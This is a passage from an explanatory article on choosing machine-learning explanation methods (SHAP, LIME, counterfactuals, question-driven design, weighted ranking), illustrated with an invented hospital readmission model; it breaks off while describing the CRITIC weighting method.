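# Choosing explanation methods for machine learning by use case, and whether the explanations lead to decisions

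## What does choosing an explanation method involve?

Machine-learning models make predictions from patterns in past data, and many are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output. An explanation method is a procedure that produces information about why or how a model gives its outputs. Researchers have published many of these methods, mostly under the name explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), and they produce different kinds of information, such as a list of weights, an altered input, a past case, or a rule. The choice of method depends on the use case, which is a particular person doing a particular task with a particular model to reach a stated decision. For example, a loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs a different method from an engineer who suspects a data error.

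One way to get an explanation is to build an interpretable model, such as a short rule list or a small linear score, that is simple enough for a person to follow directly. The other is to keep a complicated model and run a separate procedure on it after training, which produces a post-hoc explanation. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, recommend simple models where the underlying relationship is fairly simple, and post-hoc methods where only a complicated model predicts well enough.

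A simple model may predict less accurately than a complex one, though Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) note in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* that researchers disagree about how often this happens. A post-hoc explanation may misdescribe the model, so someone has to check its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what the model computes. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer interpretable models where feasible, but point out that many current systems, including large language models, have no known interpretable form.

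Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, and a global explanation concerns the model as a whole. A patient asking about her own score needs a local explanation, while a hospital deciding whether to buy the model probably needs a global one.

### One patient, several explanations

An invented example shows how the methods differ. A hospital uses this model to predict which patients will come back after discharge:

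log-odds = −3 + 0.6 × (admissions last year) + 0.1 × (medicines) + 0.8 × (lives alone)

"Lives alone" is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of readmission to the probability of no readmission, and 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts them back to a probability. The patient had 2 admissions last year, takes 8 medicines and lives alone. Her log-odds are −0.2, so her risk is 45%. The formula is short enough to be its own global explanation, so it doesn't need a post-hoc method, which makes it a good example for showing what post-hoc methods do.

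Feature attribution divides responsibility for one output among the inputs. The shares are measured from a starting point, which here is a reference patient who has no admissions, takes 4 medicines, lives with someone and has a 7% risk.

| Input | Patient | Reference patient | Weight | Attribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions last year | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Medicines | 8 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
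| Lives alone | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The attributions add up to 2.4, the difference between the reference patient's log-odds (−2.6) and the patient's (−0.2). A reader can use them to see which inputs account for that difference, and by how much. The attributions depend on the choice of reference patient. If the reference patient had also been in hospital twice, the attribution for admissions would be zero, even with the same model and the same patient.

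The best-known attribution method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the payoff. It starts with the reference patient, switches the inputs one at a time to the real patient's values, and records how far the output moves at each switch. It does this for every possible order and averages the results for each input. In log-odds, the order makes no difference because this model simply adds the inputs' contributions, and the averages are 1.2 for admissions, 0.4 for medicines and 0.8 for living alone. In probabilities, the order matters. Switching "lives alone" raises the risk by about 7 percentage points if it is switched first and 18 if it is switched last. The averages over all six orders are 19 points for admissions,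 6 for medicines and 13 for living alone, which add up to the 38 points between 7% and 45%. Three inputs require evaluating only eight combinations, but thirty would require more than a billion, so in practice the software approximates the averages.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) generates variations on the case, runs the model on them, and fits a small linear model to the results, counting the closest variations most. The slopes of this surrogate model describe how the output responds near the case. For the invented model, a perfect fit to the log-odds on the raw inputs would return the model's own weights, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.8. This ranks living alone first, whereas the SHAP values rank admissions first. Both rankings are correct, but they differ because a slope is the effect of a one-unit increase, while a SHAP value is the effect of the whole distance from the reference.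 A nurse who sees only a ranked bar chart can't tell which kind of effect it shows.

LIME also has a stability problem. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), an interview study of how organisations use explanations, reports that one firm working with lenders found LIME's results at odds with human intuition. It cites research that traces the fragility to random sampling and the choice of neighbourhood. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that nobody has specified which aspect of an explanation the neighbourhood setting is meant to control.

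A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the model's output. The method searches for the input c closest to the actual input x that gets a different result, by minimising d(x, c) subject to f(c) ≠ f(x), where f is the model and d measures distance. It suits the question "what would have had to be different?" Suppose the hospital flags everyone at 40% or above. The patient would fall below the line with five medicines instead of eight (38%), with one admission instead of two (31%), or if she lived with someone (27%). Which of these counts as closest depends on how d weighs taking three fewer medicines against living with someone. Nobody can undo an admission, and stopping three medicines to lower her score could harm her, since the number of medicines is probably a proxy for how ill she is. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations were interested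 in counterfactuals because end users understand them easily, but were unsure what the search should optimise.

Explanations by example show which training cases a prediction is based on, such as particular past patients. One technique, influence functions, estimates how giving a training case more weight would change the model's error on the case being explained. An insurer in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews hoped to use this technique to show drivers how it had priced similar people. The computation was too slow, and when it finished, many of the influential cases were outliers that mattered for every driver but weren't similar to any of them. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), an interview study in high-risk fields, found that developers and end users had different priorities for these explanations.

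The last family consists of surrogate rules. One method, Anchors, looks for conditions that are enough to keep a prediction the same. For example, the invented model flags every patient who has had at least two admissions, takes at least six medicines and lives alone. A ward manager can use a rule like this to tell when to expect the same result again, but it doesn't show how close a patient is to the threshold for being flagged.

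### Relevance and the chain from need to action

Murdoch and colleagues proposed three criteria, known as PDR, for choosing among methods like these. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the explanation captures the relationships the model has learned, which is close to what this field usually calls faithfulness. Relevance is whether the explanation gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. In their genomics example, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want different but consistent interpretations of the same model.

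An explanation can meet one of the three criteria and fail another. The attributions 1.2, 0.4 and 0.8 describe the invented model perfectly, even if that model is useless for predicting who comes back. Which criterion matters most also depends on the purpose. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that someone auditing a model for fairness may care most about descriptive accuracy, while someone using explanations to build better inputs cares about predictive accuracy. A team can estimate both kinds of accuracy from the data and the model, but to judge relevance it has to know who is reading the explanation and why. In 2019 it was useful to have relevance stated as a criterion equal to the other two.

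Still, people can gain insight without reaching a decision. Several steps lead from a person's need to what they do, and an explanation can fail at any of them.

| Link | For the invented patient | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Need | A discharge nurse has one home visit left and must decide who gets it | Nobody asks the nurse, and the developers guess |
| Question | "Why is this patient at 45%?" | The question is about the model, and the need is about whether a visit would help |
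| Method | Feature attribution | The team takes whatever is easiest to install |
| Output | 1.2, 0.4, 0.8 | The numbers misdescribe the model, or hinge on a setting such as the reference patient |
| Interpretation | Past admissions and living alone raise the score most | The nurse reads 0.8 as 80%, or as proof of a cause |
| Conclusion | Isolation is a problem that a visit could ease | The attribution holds no evidence that visits reduce readmissions |
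| Action | The nurse books the visit | She lacks the authority, or would have booked it anyway |

Getting from a question to a method takes more than looking it up. Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021) argue in *How to choose an Explainability Method?* that stakeholders' needs and methods' properties are different in nature. Stakeholders (anyone who builds, uses, checks or is affected by the model) describe their needs in the language of their own work, while the properties of methods are algorithmic. One property may serve several needs, and one need may depend on several seemingly unrelated properties. Without a mapping between needs and properties, people fall back on convenience. In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues of 34 users of post-hoc methods, about 70% of them academics, 53% had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% because it was popular,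 and 29% because rigorous research backed it.

Later in the process, 44% of the same respondents did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same share had trouble explaining the results to end users. Practitioners in another interview study, *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), also struggled to explain results to users and business colleagues, because reading the output of these tools takes technical knowledge. Technical knowledge does not guarantee understanding, however. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, describes a 2020 experiment in which data scientists over-trusted visualisations they did not fully understand and talked themselves out of suspicions about the model. Studies from 2023 to 2025 also found this.

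Garouani and colleagues observe that most research addresses why a model made a prediction but does not give the recipient a next step. They credit counterfactuals with some help to end users, but not to developers. An explanation is actionable if it lets an identified person make a decision they would not otherwise have made. This is a stricter test than any of the PDR criteria.

Research has focused mostly on the output of explanation methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify the claims of 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, which concerns only that output, and 11% claimed a user study. The classifier agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers, so the figures are approximate, but the gap is far too wide to be due to classification errors.

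### Who has received the explanations

For a long time, explanations usually went to engineers. Bhatt and colleagues spoke to roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations, including around twenty data scientists who were not yet using explanation methods. Where organisations did use them, the explanations mostly went to machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug a model or check it before release. Of the eight deployments listed in the paper, five served engineers, three served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators, and none served the people whose loans or posts were at stake. This was because explanations often clashed with expert judgement, partly because the models had picked up spurious correlations, while some took too long to compute and some could have exposed private data. Most of the organisations already using explanations belonged to the Partnership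 on AI, a non-profit with an interest in good practice, so the sample, if anything, makes practice across the field look better than it is.

That finding dates from before 2020, and practice has changed since, at least inside companies. Explanation work was mostly improvised in the pre-2022 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed. In those from 2023 onwards, it is more often planned and repeatable, and practitioners adapt SHAP and LIME to show the features that matter to a given stakeholder. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of the firms using AI employed some explanation method. Feature importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%) were the most common. The survey counted methods, not recipients, so it doesn't show whether any of the explanations reached people outside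 the risk department.

The news industry looks different. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers and product owners at nine news organisations. No organisation explicitly reported using explanation algorithms for any purpose, although one interviewee guessed that the engineers "probably use everything". Three organisations had internal dashboards that helped engineers and editors discuss the recommendations. One engineer doubted that readers cared, because only one person, a student, had got in touch about the recommender in its first year.

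The old finding still holds fairly well outside the companies. Deng and colleagues conclude that end users' role in responsible-AI work as a whole remains largely indirect and comes late, after the core features are final. No one seems to have repeated the original interviews with a comparable sample, so the size of the shift is unknown. One complaint from those interviews has persisted. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations had no framework for deciding why they wanted an explanation, and in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, nearly a quarter of respondents, all of whom had used these methods, said they had not known which one to choose.

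## How do frameworks get from a person's need to a type of explanation?

Frameworks for choosing an explanation method begin with the people who will receive the explanation. Some classify these people by role, and others by what they know or want, but none of these schemes specifies which technique to use. Question-driven design comes closer, because designers collect the questions people have about a model and match them to techniques that can answer them. We can compare these approaches using the invented hospital, where a model puts a patient's risk of readmission at 45% and a discharge nurse has one home visit left to give.

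### Roles, knowledge and wishes

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts people into six roles by what they do in relation to a machine-learning system. One person can hold several roles.

| Role | In the invented hospital | What this person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The software team | To improve the model |
| Operator | The nurse, when she opens the record and reads the score | To give the system the right data and pass on something useful |
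| Executor | The nurse again, when she decides who gets the visit | To make a good decision |
| Decision-subject | The patient | To know why, and perhaps to challenge or change the decision |
| Data-subject | Past patients whose records trained the model | To know how their data affects other people |
| Examiner | An auditor | To check the system, or to investigate what it did |

The list is most useful for the people a team would otherwise forget. Past patients never see a score, so Tomsett and colleagues argue that explaining outputs does not help them. They need information about how the system works and the data it was trained on. Suppose one of them asks the hospital to delete her record. If the model compares each new patient with stored ones, deleting it can change the outputs at once, whereas a neural network stays the same until someone retrains it. She may want to know which kind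 of model the hospital uses before she asks.

Roles can be hard to assign in medicine. Tomsett and colleagues debated who the executor is when a doctor uses a system for diagnosis or treatment advice. The doctor chooses among the options and is responsible for the choice, but the patient, or a parent or legal representative, ultimately decides on the treatment. The patient in the invented hospital can refuse the visit. If she counts as an executor, she needs an explanation that helps her decide, as well as one that helps her complain. People's goals can also conflict. For example, a lender may not want applicants to understand a credit score well enough to game it. Tomsett and colleagues arrived at the roles by discussing scenarios and reading earlier work, so the needs in the table are informed guesses about what people in those roles want.

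Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object that a role combines what people know with what they need, so they describe the two separately. Knowledge can be formal (textbook theory), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience), and it can concern machine learning, the field the data comes from, or the milieu, meaning the physical and social surroundings. Needs have three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. The middle level has seven objectives, such as debugging the model, justifying an action or contesting a decision. The bottom level has five tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable. The same task can serve several objectives.

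This changes what the hospital would show the patient. She knows nothing about machine learning, but she knows that her sister moved in last month, so the "lives alone" entry in her record is out of date. Correcting it would bring her predicted risk below the 40% at which the hospital flags patients. In the role-based model, improving the system is the creators' job, but Suresh and colleagues point out that people with personal knowledge may be the first to notice an error, since they bear the consequences. The hospital can turn this into an explanation requirement, a stated condition that an explanation must meet for a given stakeholder and task. In this case, the patient must be able to see the inputs behind her score, in words plain enough for her to check them.

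The separation also matters when two people have the same question. Suppose two mortgage applicants ask why they were rejected. One wants to qualify next year, so a counterfactual explanation is useful to him, for example that an income $3,000 higher would have got him the loan. The other lives in an area where lenders have long refused mortgages, and he wants to contest the decision. Suresh and colleagues argue that evidence of discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour by the model would help him more, and that a counterfactual puts the burden of change on him. Both applicants have the same role, so a team that knew only their role could easily pick the wrong method.

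To check their vocabulary, Suresh and colleagues coded 58 papers on interpretability, with at least two of the researchers coding each paper. Every category appeared in more than one paper. Debugging and justifying a decision each appeared in 21 papers, contesting a decision in 7, and finding out how one's data is used in 6. A few needs did not fit, including persuading the user, which is a goal of the company deploying the system rather than the person using it. The coding shows that the categories are broad enough for the literature, but it did not test whether teams that use them end up with better explanations.

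Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, start from people's wishes, which they call desiderata. They distinguish users, developers, affected parties, deployers (such as a hospital manager who buys a system) and regulators. They collected nearly thirty wishes, including fairness, usability, safety and legal compliance, from more than 100 publications. Most of those publications only claimed that explanations help to fulfil a wish, and few tested the claim.

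In this framework, an explanation method provides information, the information helps someone understand the system, and that understanding affects whether the person's need is met. Context affects the later steps. For example, a nurse with ten discharges before noon will probably get less out of the same chart than she would on a quiet day. A team is supposed to work backwards, starting with the need, then asking what someone would have to understand for it to be met, and only then looking for information and a method.

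Langer and colleagues also separate two ways a wish can be satisfied. It is satisfied substantially if the system has the desired property, and epistemically if the person can tell whether it does. Suppose the patient wants the hospital to allocate visits fairly. An explanation can show that living alone adds 0.8 to the log-odds, and she or the hospital can then judge whether that is fair to an equally frail patient who lives with a husband who can't help. The explanation doesn't make the allocation any fairer unless someone changes the model or the policy.

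This is the most practical idea in the three frameworks because a team can use it to find out what went wrong. If the nurse is dissatisfied and doesn't understand the score, a better explanation may help. If she understands it but still can't tell whether a visit would do any good, she needs evidence about visits, which replacing SHAP with LIME won't provide.

Better understanding can even make a wish harder to satisfy. A user who learns where a system fails may trust it less, which is a problem for a manager who wants staff to accept it. Langer and colleagues cite their own earlier study of automated personnel selection, in which extra information made the system seem more transparent but reduced acceptance. A team therefore has to decide whose wishes come first, and the model has no rule for that. It also doesn't list which methods suit which wishes, a job that Langer and colleagues consider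 far too big for a single paper.

### The XAI Question Bank

An engineer can do more with a question like "Why is this patient at 45%?" than with a nurse's wish to trust the model. The nurse can ask the question without knowing any machine learning, and the engineer can look for a technique that answers it.

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled a list of such questions, the XAI Question Bank. They started from the techniques, sorting published explanation methods by what a user would see and then working out which questions each method could answer. They took four categories (How, Why, Why not and What if) from earlier research on context-aware software, which adapts to the user's surroundings. They derived two more from the techniques. "How to be that" covers what would have to change to get a different prediction, and "How to still be this" covers what could change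 without affecting it. They also included categories for training data, performance and output, making nine in total.

The researchers then interviewed 20 user-experience and design practitioners at IBM, mostly from different products. Most first listed the questions they expected users to have about the AI, then went through cards showing the question bank's categories. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the nine categories covered 124 of them (73%). The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 as too specific to a product. The remaining 24 led to five new forms of question, about topics such as how the system changes over time and what its terms mean.

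That is a respectable result for a list that started from the technical literature, but the questions came from designers speaking on behalf of users, and the designers all worked for one company. Both the result and the designers' rankings should therefore be read with caution. Why and Why not often ranked first. Performance repeatedly ranked last, especially for users without a background in AI. What if and the two "How to" categories did not rank high, and only three of the user questions belonged to them.

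The interviews also showed why the category alone isn't enough. A designer of a supply-chain tool said users ask why a delivery will be late so they can decide what to do next. They can do nothing about the weather, but a small hold-up may be worth a phone call. A designer of a retail tool was unhappy with LIME because it could attribute a poor sales forecast to a pair of trousers being boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would sell better. People who ask why often have an alternative in mind, and a list of influential features leaves it out. Another designer reported that doctors dislike explanations that amount to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it".

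### Question-driven design in a hospital

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, built a four-step design process around the question bank. They developed it in workshops with 11 volunteers at the same company and revised it using comments from 10 more people. They then took it to a team working with a large hospital on a system to predict adverse events, such as unplanned hospitalisation. The model was a recurrent neural network, a type suited to sequences such as a medical history, and was trained mainly on claims to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme.

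The process starts with *question elicitation*. Designers agree with users on what the AI is for, then ask which questions it must answer to be useful, effective and trustworthy. For each question, they then ask why the person wants to know and what a good answer would look like. In the hospital project, nine doctors and research nurses took part, four from the company and five from the hospital. Each came up with 3 to 12 questions, for a total of 54. The participant with 12 questions had worked with AI systems a great deal. She wanted to know the main risk factors for a patient, what had worked for similar patients, and which medical conditions the training data covered.

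In *question analysis*, designers group the questions into categories and decide which to answer first. The hospital team decided by counting the questions. Designers also analyse the reasons behind the questions separately, because one question can have several reasons. The team drew five requirements from 37 interview passages. The system should help clinicians discover things about a patient that aren't obvious, find the most actionable next step, decide whether a patient needs more of their time, and judge whether a particular prediction is reliable. It should also make them more confident in using it. Participants who asked why a patient was at risk had reasons that ranged across the first four requirements.

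In the next step, *mapping questions to modelling solutions*, designers and engineers look for techniques together. Liao and colleagues provide a guide for this, which is abridged below with questions for the invented patient.

| Category | Question | What the explanation contains | Example techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model score patients in general? | Feature weights, rules or a decision tree for the whole model | Global feature importance, surrogate tree |
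| Why | Why is she at 45%? | Key features, a rule she fits, or similar patients with the same prediction | SHAP, LIME, Anchors |
| Why not | Why isn't she low-risk? | What would have to differ, or typical low-risk patients | Contrastive Explanation Method |
| How to be that | What would bring her below 40%? | Features to change, or very similar patients with a different prediction | Counterfactuals, Contrastive Explanation Method |
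| How to still be this | What could change and leave her flagged? | Ranges or rules that keep the prediction the same | Anchors |
| What if | What if she took one medicine fewer? | The prediction after that change | Partial dependence plots |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | Error rates, uncertainty, known weaknesses | Precision and recall, model cards |
| Data | Which patients did it learn from? | Source, size, coverage and possible biases | Datasheets |
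| Output | What is the score for? | Scope of the output and advice on using it | Model cards |

Partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes as one input changes. Model cards and datasheets are standard documents describing a model and its training data. The last three categories don't need an explanation algorithm, which is easy to overlook because researchers mostly discuss LIME and SHAP.

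The hospital team gave priority to four categories.

| Category | Participants who asked, out of 9 | What the team chose |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 9 | The patient's features, ranked by their contribution to the predicted risk |
| How to be that | 6 | Features whose change would lower the predicted risk |
| Data | 5 | Source, size, demographics and missing types of data |
| Performance | 4 | An uncertainty estimate with each prediction |

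Six of nine clinicians asked how to lower the risk, although the designers in the 2020 interviews had seen little demand for that kind of question. The designers may not have thought of it, since few commercial products offered such explanations at the time. Nine people are too few to overturn a ranking, and the products were different, but the clinicians' questions are a reason to ask users directly.

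For the Why questions, the guide pointed to LIME and SHAP, among others. The team chose a feature-importance analysis for which it could reuse code from an earlier project. So the users' questions determined the type of explanation, but convenience influenced the choice of technique, as it did for about half the respondents in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey.

The choice for Performance is harder to defend. Clinicians had asked where the model was weak, such as which patient populations it might work worse for. The engineers could have produced general statements about this but doubted that such statements would be reliable or useful, so the team showed the model's uncertainty for each patient. A doctor can see from an error bar that one prediction is uncertain, but not that the model does badly on, say, patients with kidney disease, for whom the error bars may still be narrow. Designers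 in the 2020 interviews had also repeatedly dismissed confidence scores because users could not tell what to do with them.

The last step is *iterative design and evaluation*, in which the team builds a prototype and checks it against the requirements. The "How to be that" explanation failed at this step. The team had used the Contrastive Explanation Method, which finds the features that would alter the prediction most if changed and quantifies each effect. The first design listed past emergency visits and mood disorders among the risk factors to eliminate, but nobody can eliminate a past visit, and the design didn't include any guidance on treating the other factors. One clinician had already warned in the interviews that suggestions must come with reasonable actions at reasonable cost: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July."

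The engineers then constrained the algorithm to stop it from suggesting features they considered unchangeable. Designers and data scientists listed the features that came up most often and, with help from healthcare experts, linked them to guidelines and resources where possible. In the new prototype, "pneumonia risk" came with information about the vaccine and a link to order it, and "smoking" came with information about quitting and links to support programmes.

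This is a real improvement, and most of it came from the experts rather than the model. The algorithm identified smoking as a feature that raised the prediction. The experts added by hand that quitting helps and that a particular programme is available. Liao and colleagues leave out the final system and the last round of user research for proprietary reasons, so the published case ends with a prototype. It contains no evidence that the explanations changed how clinicians treated patients.

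### Three questions about the invented patient

The nurse in the invented hospital might begin with the Why question "Why is this risk high?", for which feature attribution is a natural choice. For this patient, it ranks past admissions first, living alone second and the medicines last. The guide equally allows a rule or a set of similar past patients, so the choice should depend on why the nurse is asking. The attribution is enough if she wants to know whether she has overlooked something about the patient. If she doubts the score itself, she would probably learn more from seeing twenty similar patients and how many of them returned to the hospital.

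The question "What would lower it?" belongs under "How to be that." The patient has three counterfactuals. The hospital team's first fix would remove the one that undoes an admission, and the ward can't order her to follow the one that involves finding a flatmate, which leaves the one about stopping medicines. Stopping one medicine would lower her predicted risk from 45% to 42.6%, and stopping two would lower it to 40.1%, but she would have to stop a third to come off the flagged list.

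The second fix would attach an action to the feature, such as a link to book a medication review with a pharmacist. The review may well be a good idea, since a patient on eight medicines could be taking one she doesn't need. But the case for it rests on clinical judgement, because the model contains no information about what happens when someone stops a medicine. The display should make it hard for the nurse to misread the 2.4 points as the benefit of stopping one. The size of the effect does show that nothing the ward can do about the inputs will change the score much, so trying to lower it is a poor use of the nurse's time.

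To answer "How often is the model wrong?", the hospital needs to test the model on patients it has not learned from, because this patient's record can't show how often it errs. Suppose the model flags 200 of 1,000 past discharges, and 100 of those patients come back. Of the 800 it doesn't flag, 50 come back. Half of the flags are false alarms, and the model misses a third of the 150 patients who return. The misses may matter more to the nurse, because nobody is likely to visit those patients.

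The clinicians in the hospital project would probably have wanted a breakdown too. Suppose 30 of the 150 returning patients have dementia, and the model misses 20 of them and 30 of the other 120. The overall miss rate is 33%, but it is 67% for patients with dementia and 25% for everyone else, so the absence of a flag is not very reassuring for a patient with dementia. An attribution chart would not show this difference, even if it were faithful to the model.

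The nurse and the engineer should also agree early on what they mean by "wrong". If the model's probabilities are accurate, about 55 of every 100 patients with a prediction of 45% will stay well, so a patient staying well doesn't by itself make the prediction wrong. Error rates like those above measure the results of the hospital's decision to flag everyone at 40% or more, so they would change if the hospital changed that threshold.

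### What the questions leave out

Liao and colleagues made the question bank for supervised models, which learn from labelled examples and produce a prediction or recommendation for each case. A second project that used their process, on crime analytics, didn't fit this description because users configured their own models as well as reading predictions, and new kinds of question came up about the configuration and the data it required. Generative systems fit the categories even less well. If a language model drafts a discharge summary, there is no score to raise or lower, and a nurse is likely to ask which note a sentence came from. That resembles a Why question, but using SHAP values to explain a risk score doesn't show how to answer it.

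People may also not know what to ask. In the hospital project, participants with more experience of AI asked more questions, and a wider range of them. A nurse who has never heard that training data can be unrepresentative is unlikely to ask about it, though she might need the answer more than anyone. Liao and colleagues suggest using the question bank, which by then had 50 questions, as a checklist from which users pick the ones that apply. A team without access to users can go through the list itself. The checklist helps with blind spots, but people may tick questions they would never have asked. Because the list began with existing techniques, it is also weighted towards questions that engineers already know how to answer. It seems better to ask openly first and bring out the list afterwards, as in the 2020 interviews.

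Ranking categories by how often people ask about them has a similar weakness, because a rare question may matter more than a common one. One doctor who asks whether the training data included patients on dialysis could prevent more harm than nine who ask for the main risk factors. The process also allows teams to vote on priorities instead, weighing value to users against feasibility, but then the result depends on who votes.

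Even a well-chosen question leaves several methods to choose from. The Why row of the guide includes attributions, rules and similar cases, and each comes in several versions that can give conflicting explanations. Liao and colleagues describe the guide as a suggestion and note that it doesn't cover technical concerns, such as whether a post-hoc explanation is reliable enough for the setting. A team still has to compare the candidates, for instance by scoring them against weighted requirements. The timing of the questions also matters. The hospital team had already picked its neural network for its performance. If the questions had come first, the team could have considered a simpler, interpretable model that would not have needed post-hoc explanations.

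The most serious problem is that putting a question into a category can change what gets answered. The participant with 12 questions wanted to know what clinicians had done for patients with the same risk profile who did well. The researchers classified this as "How to be that", and the team answered that category by showing which feature changes would lower the prediction. No explanation of the risk model could tell her which treatments those patients received or how well they worked. To answer her, the hospital would need records of treatments and outcomes, and a way to account for sicker patients getting different treatment.

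The nurse is in the same position. Even with good answers to all three of her questions, she may have one visit to give and two patients on her list, both at 45%. She needs to know which of them would gain more from the visit, and none of the nine categories leads to an answer.

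## Can methods be ranked against weighted requirements?

When the nurse in the invented hospital asks why her patient is at 45%, engineers using question-driven design still have to choose among attributions, rules and similar cases. They could score each candidate on every requirement, weight the requirements by how much they matter to the nurse, and add up the weighted scores. Getting sound scores and weights is much harder than calculating the totals, and nobody seems to have tested whether teams that use such a ranking end up with better explanations.

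### Matching two documents

A team has to describe both the methods and the requirements before it can compare them. Vermeire and colleagues propose an ID card for each method and a needs card for each use case. The ID card covers which data and models the method works with, what kind of explanation it produces, how to run the code, and how the computation behaves, including its speed, faithfulness and any randomness. Researchers would fill in each ID card once and reuse it. The needs card covers the use case, the stakeholder's role and background, the information the stakeholder wants, and constraints such as time and privacy. An expert fills it in by questioning the stakeholder and, on technical points, the people who built the model. The questions include whether an interpretable model is an option.

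For the hospital, part of the comparison might look like this.

| Question for the nurse | Her answer | What to check on the ID cards |
|---|---|---|
| General insight, or one case? | One patient at a time | Scope |
| May the explanation approximate the model? | Only slightly | Faithfulness |
| How quickly do you need it? | While the record is open | Computing cost |
| How long do you have to read it? | About a minute | Size, format, and whether it uses the original inputs |
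| Can it show other patients' records? | No | Type of information provided |
| Should similar patients get similar explanations? | Yes | Consistency, randomness |

The answer about other patients' records rules out similar past cases, at least in their raw form. The answer about reading time is harder to use because three properties affect reading time. A short list of transformed variables could take the nurse longer to read than a long list of familiar ones. Vermeire and colleagues therefore leave the matching to the expert, who records the reasons for the choice and its drawbacks. In 2021 they were still interviewing stakeholders to refine the needs card and had not yet checked whether the matched methods satisfied stakeholders.

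Sokol and Flach's *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2020) lists more properties to compare, in five groups: functional (whether the method can work in this setting), operational (how people interact with it), usability (what matters to the recipient), safety (privacy and security) and validation (how it has been tested). Vermeire and colleagues object that the list mixes properties of methods with needs of people. "Privacy", for example, could mean hiding the model, an input or another patient's record. A general entry is too vague for any particular hospital, and one written for that hospital is no use to another. The objection is fair, but the fact sheets have a clear advantage in covering validation. The ID card has no entry for it, so a team can't learn from the card whether anyone has tried the method on people.

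### Two methods and two sets of weights

Suppose the engineers have narrowed the choice to two methods and scored each from 0 to 1.

| | Faithfulness | Stability | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Method B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The simplest way to rank methods is by a weighted sum, S = Σ wⱼxⱼ, where xⱼ is the method's score on criterion j and wⱼ is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1 and should come from the stakeholders' needs. An auditor might choose 0.5 for faithfulness, 0.2 for stability and 0.3 for comprehensibility, in which case method A scores higher than method B, 0.73 to 0.67. A nurse who has only a minute might choose 0.3 for faithfulness, 0.2 for stability and 0.5 for comprehensibility, and method B then scores higher, 0.73 to 0.63.

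Neither the auditor nor the nurse has made a mistake. If the weight of stability stays at 0.2, A ranks first whenever the weight of faithfulness is above 0.425. They can therefore discuss whether the hospital should set that weight above or below 0.425, instead of arguing about which method is better. This is probably the best reason to write the weights down.

A weighted sum also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a very low score on another. An explanation that scored 0.1 on faithfulness and 1.0 on the other two criteria would get 0.73 with the nurse's weights, the same as method B. It would be clear and stable but almost unrelated to what the model computes. A team can prevent this by setting a minimum faithfulness score and dropping every method below it before applying the weights.

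The scores can also be wrong, so a ranking that holds under every choice of weights can still be mistaken. With the auditor's weights, A's lead disappears if its measured faithfulness is 0.12 too high. A method C that scored 0.85, 0.75 and 0.35 would be below A on every criterion, so no choice of weights could put it ahead. But if A's measured scores were each 0.1 too high, C would be the better method.

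### The two-phase procedure

Matejová and Paralič (2025), in *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods*, built a tool that automates much of this. They took an existing list of 249 post-hoc methods and kept the 113 with available source code. The tool's first phase filters these by what the user specifies: the type of data and model, whether the explanation should be local or global, whether the model sorts cases into classes or predicts a number, and what form the output should take. Because the original list covers post-hoc methods, the results never include using a simpler model instead.

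In the second phase, users upload a table of scores with a row for each method and a column for each criterion, and mark whether high or low values are good. The tool doesn't produce the scores, so users have to run the methods, survey people, or find a published benchmark. They then weight the criteria in one of three ways.

*Direct rating* is a number from 1 to 10 for each criterion.

In *pairwise comparison*, the user compares criteria two at a time and rates how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The ratings form a matrix M, and the weights are the vector w that solves Mw = λw, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of M. Ratings can contradict each other, so the tool also calculates a consistency ratio, [(λ − n) / (n − 1)] / R, where n is the number of criteria and R is the average value of the bracketed term for random ratings.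 A ratio above 0.10 usually means the user should reconsider their ratings. Matejová and Paralič recommend three to seven criteria, and nine at most.

*CRITIC* (Criteria Importance Through Intercriteria Correlation) needs no opinions at all. It calculates the weights from the table of scores:

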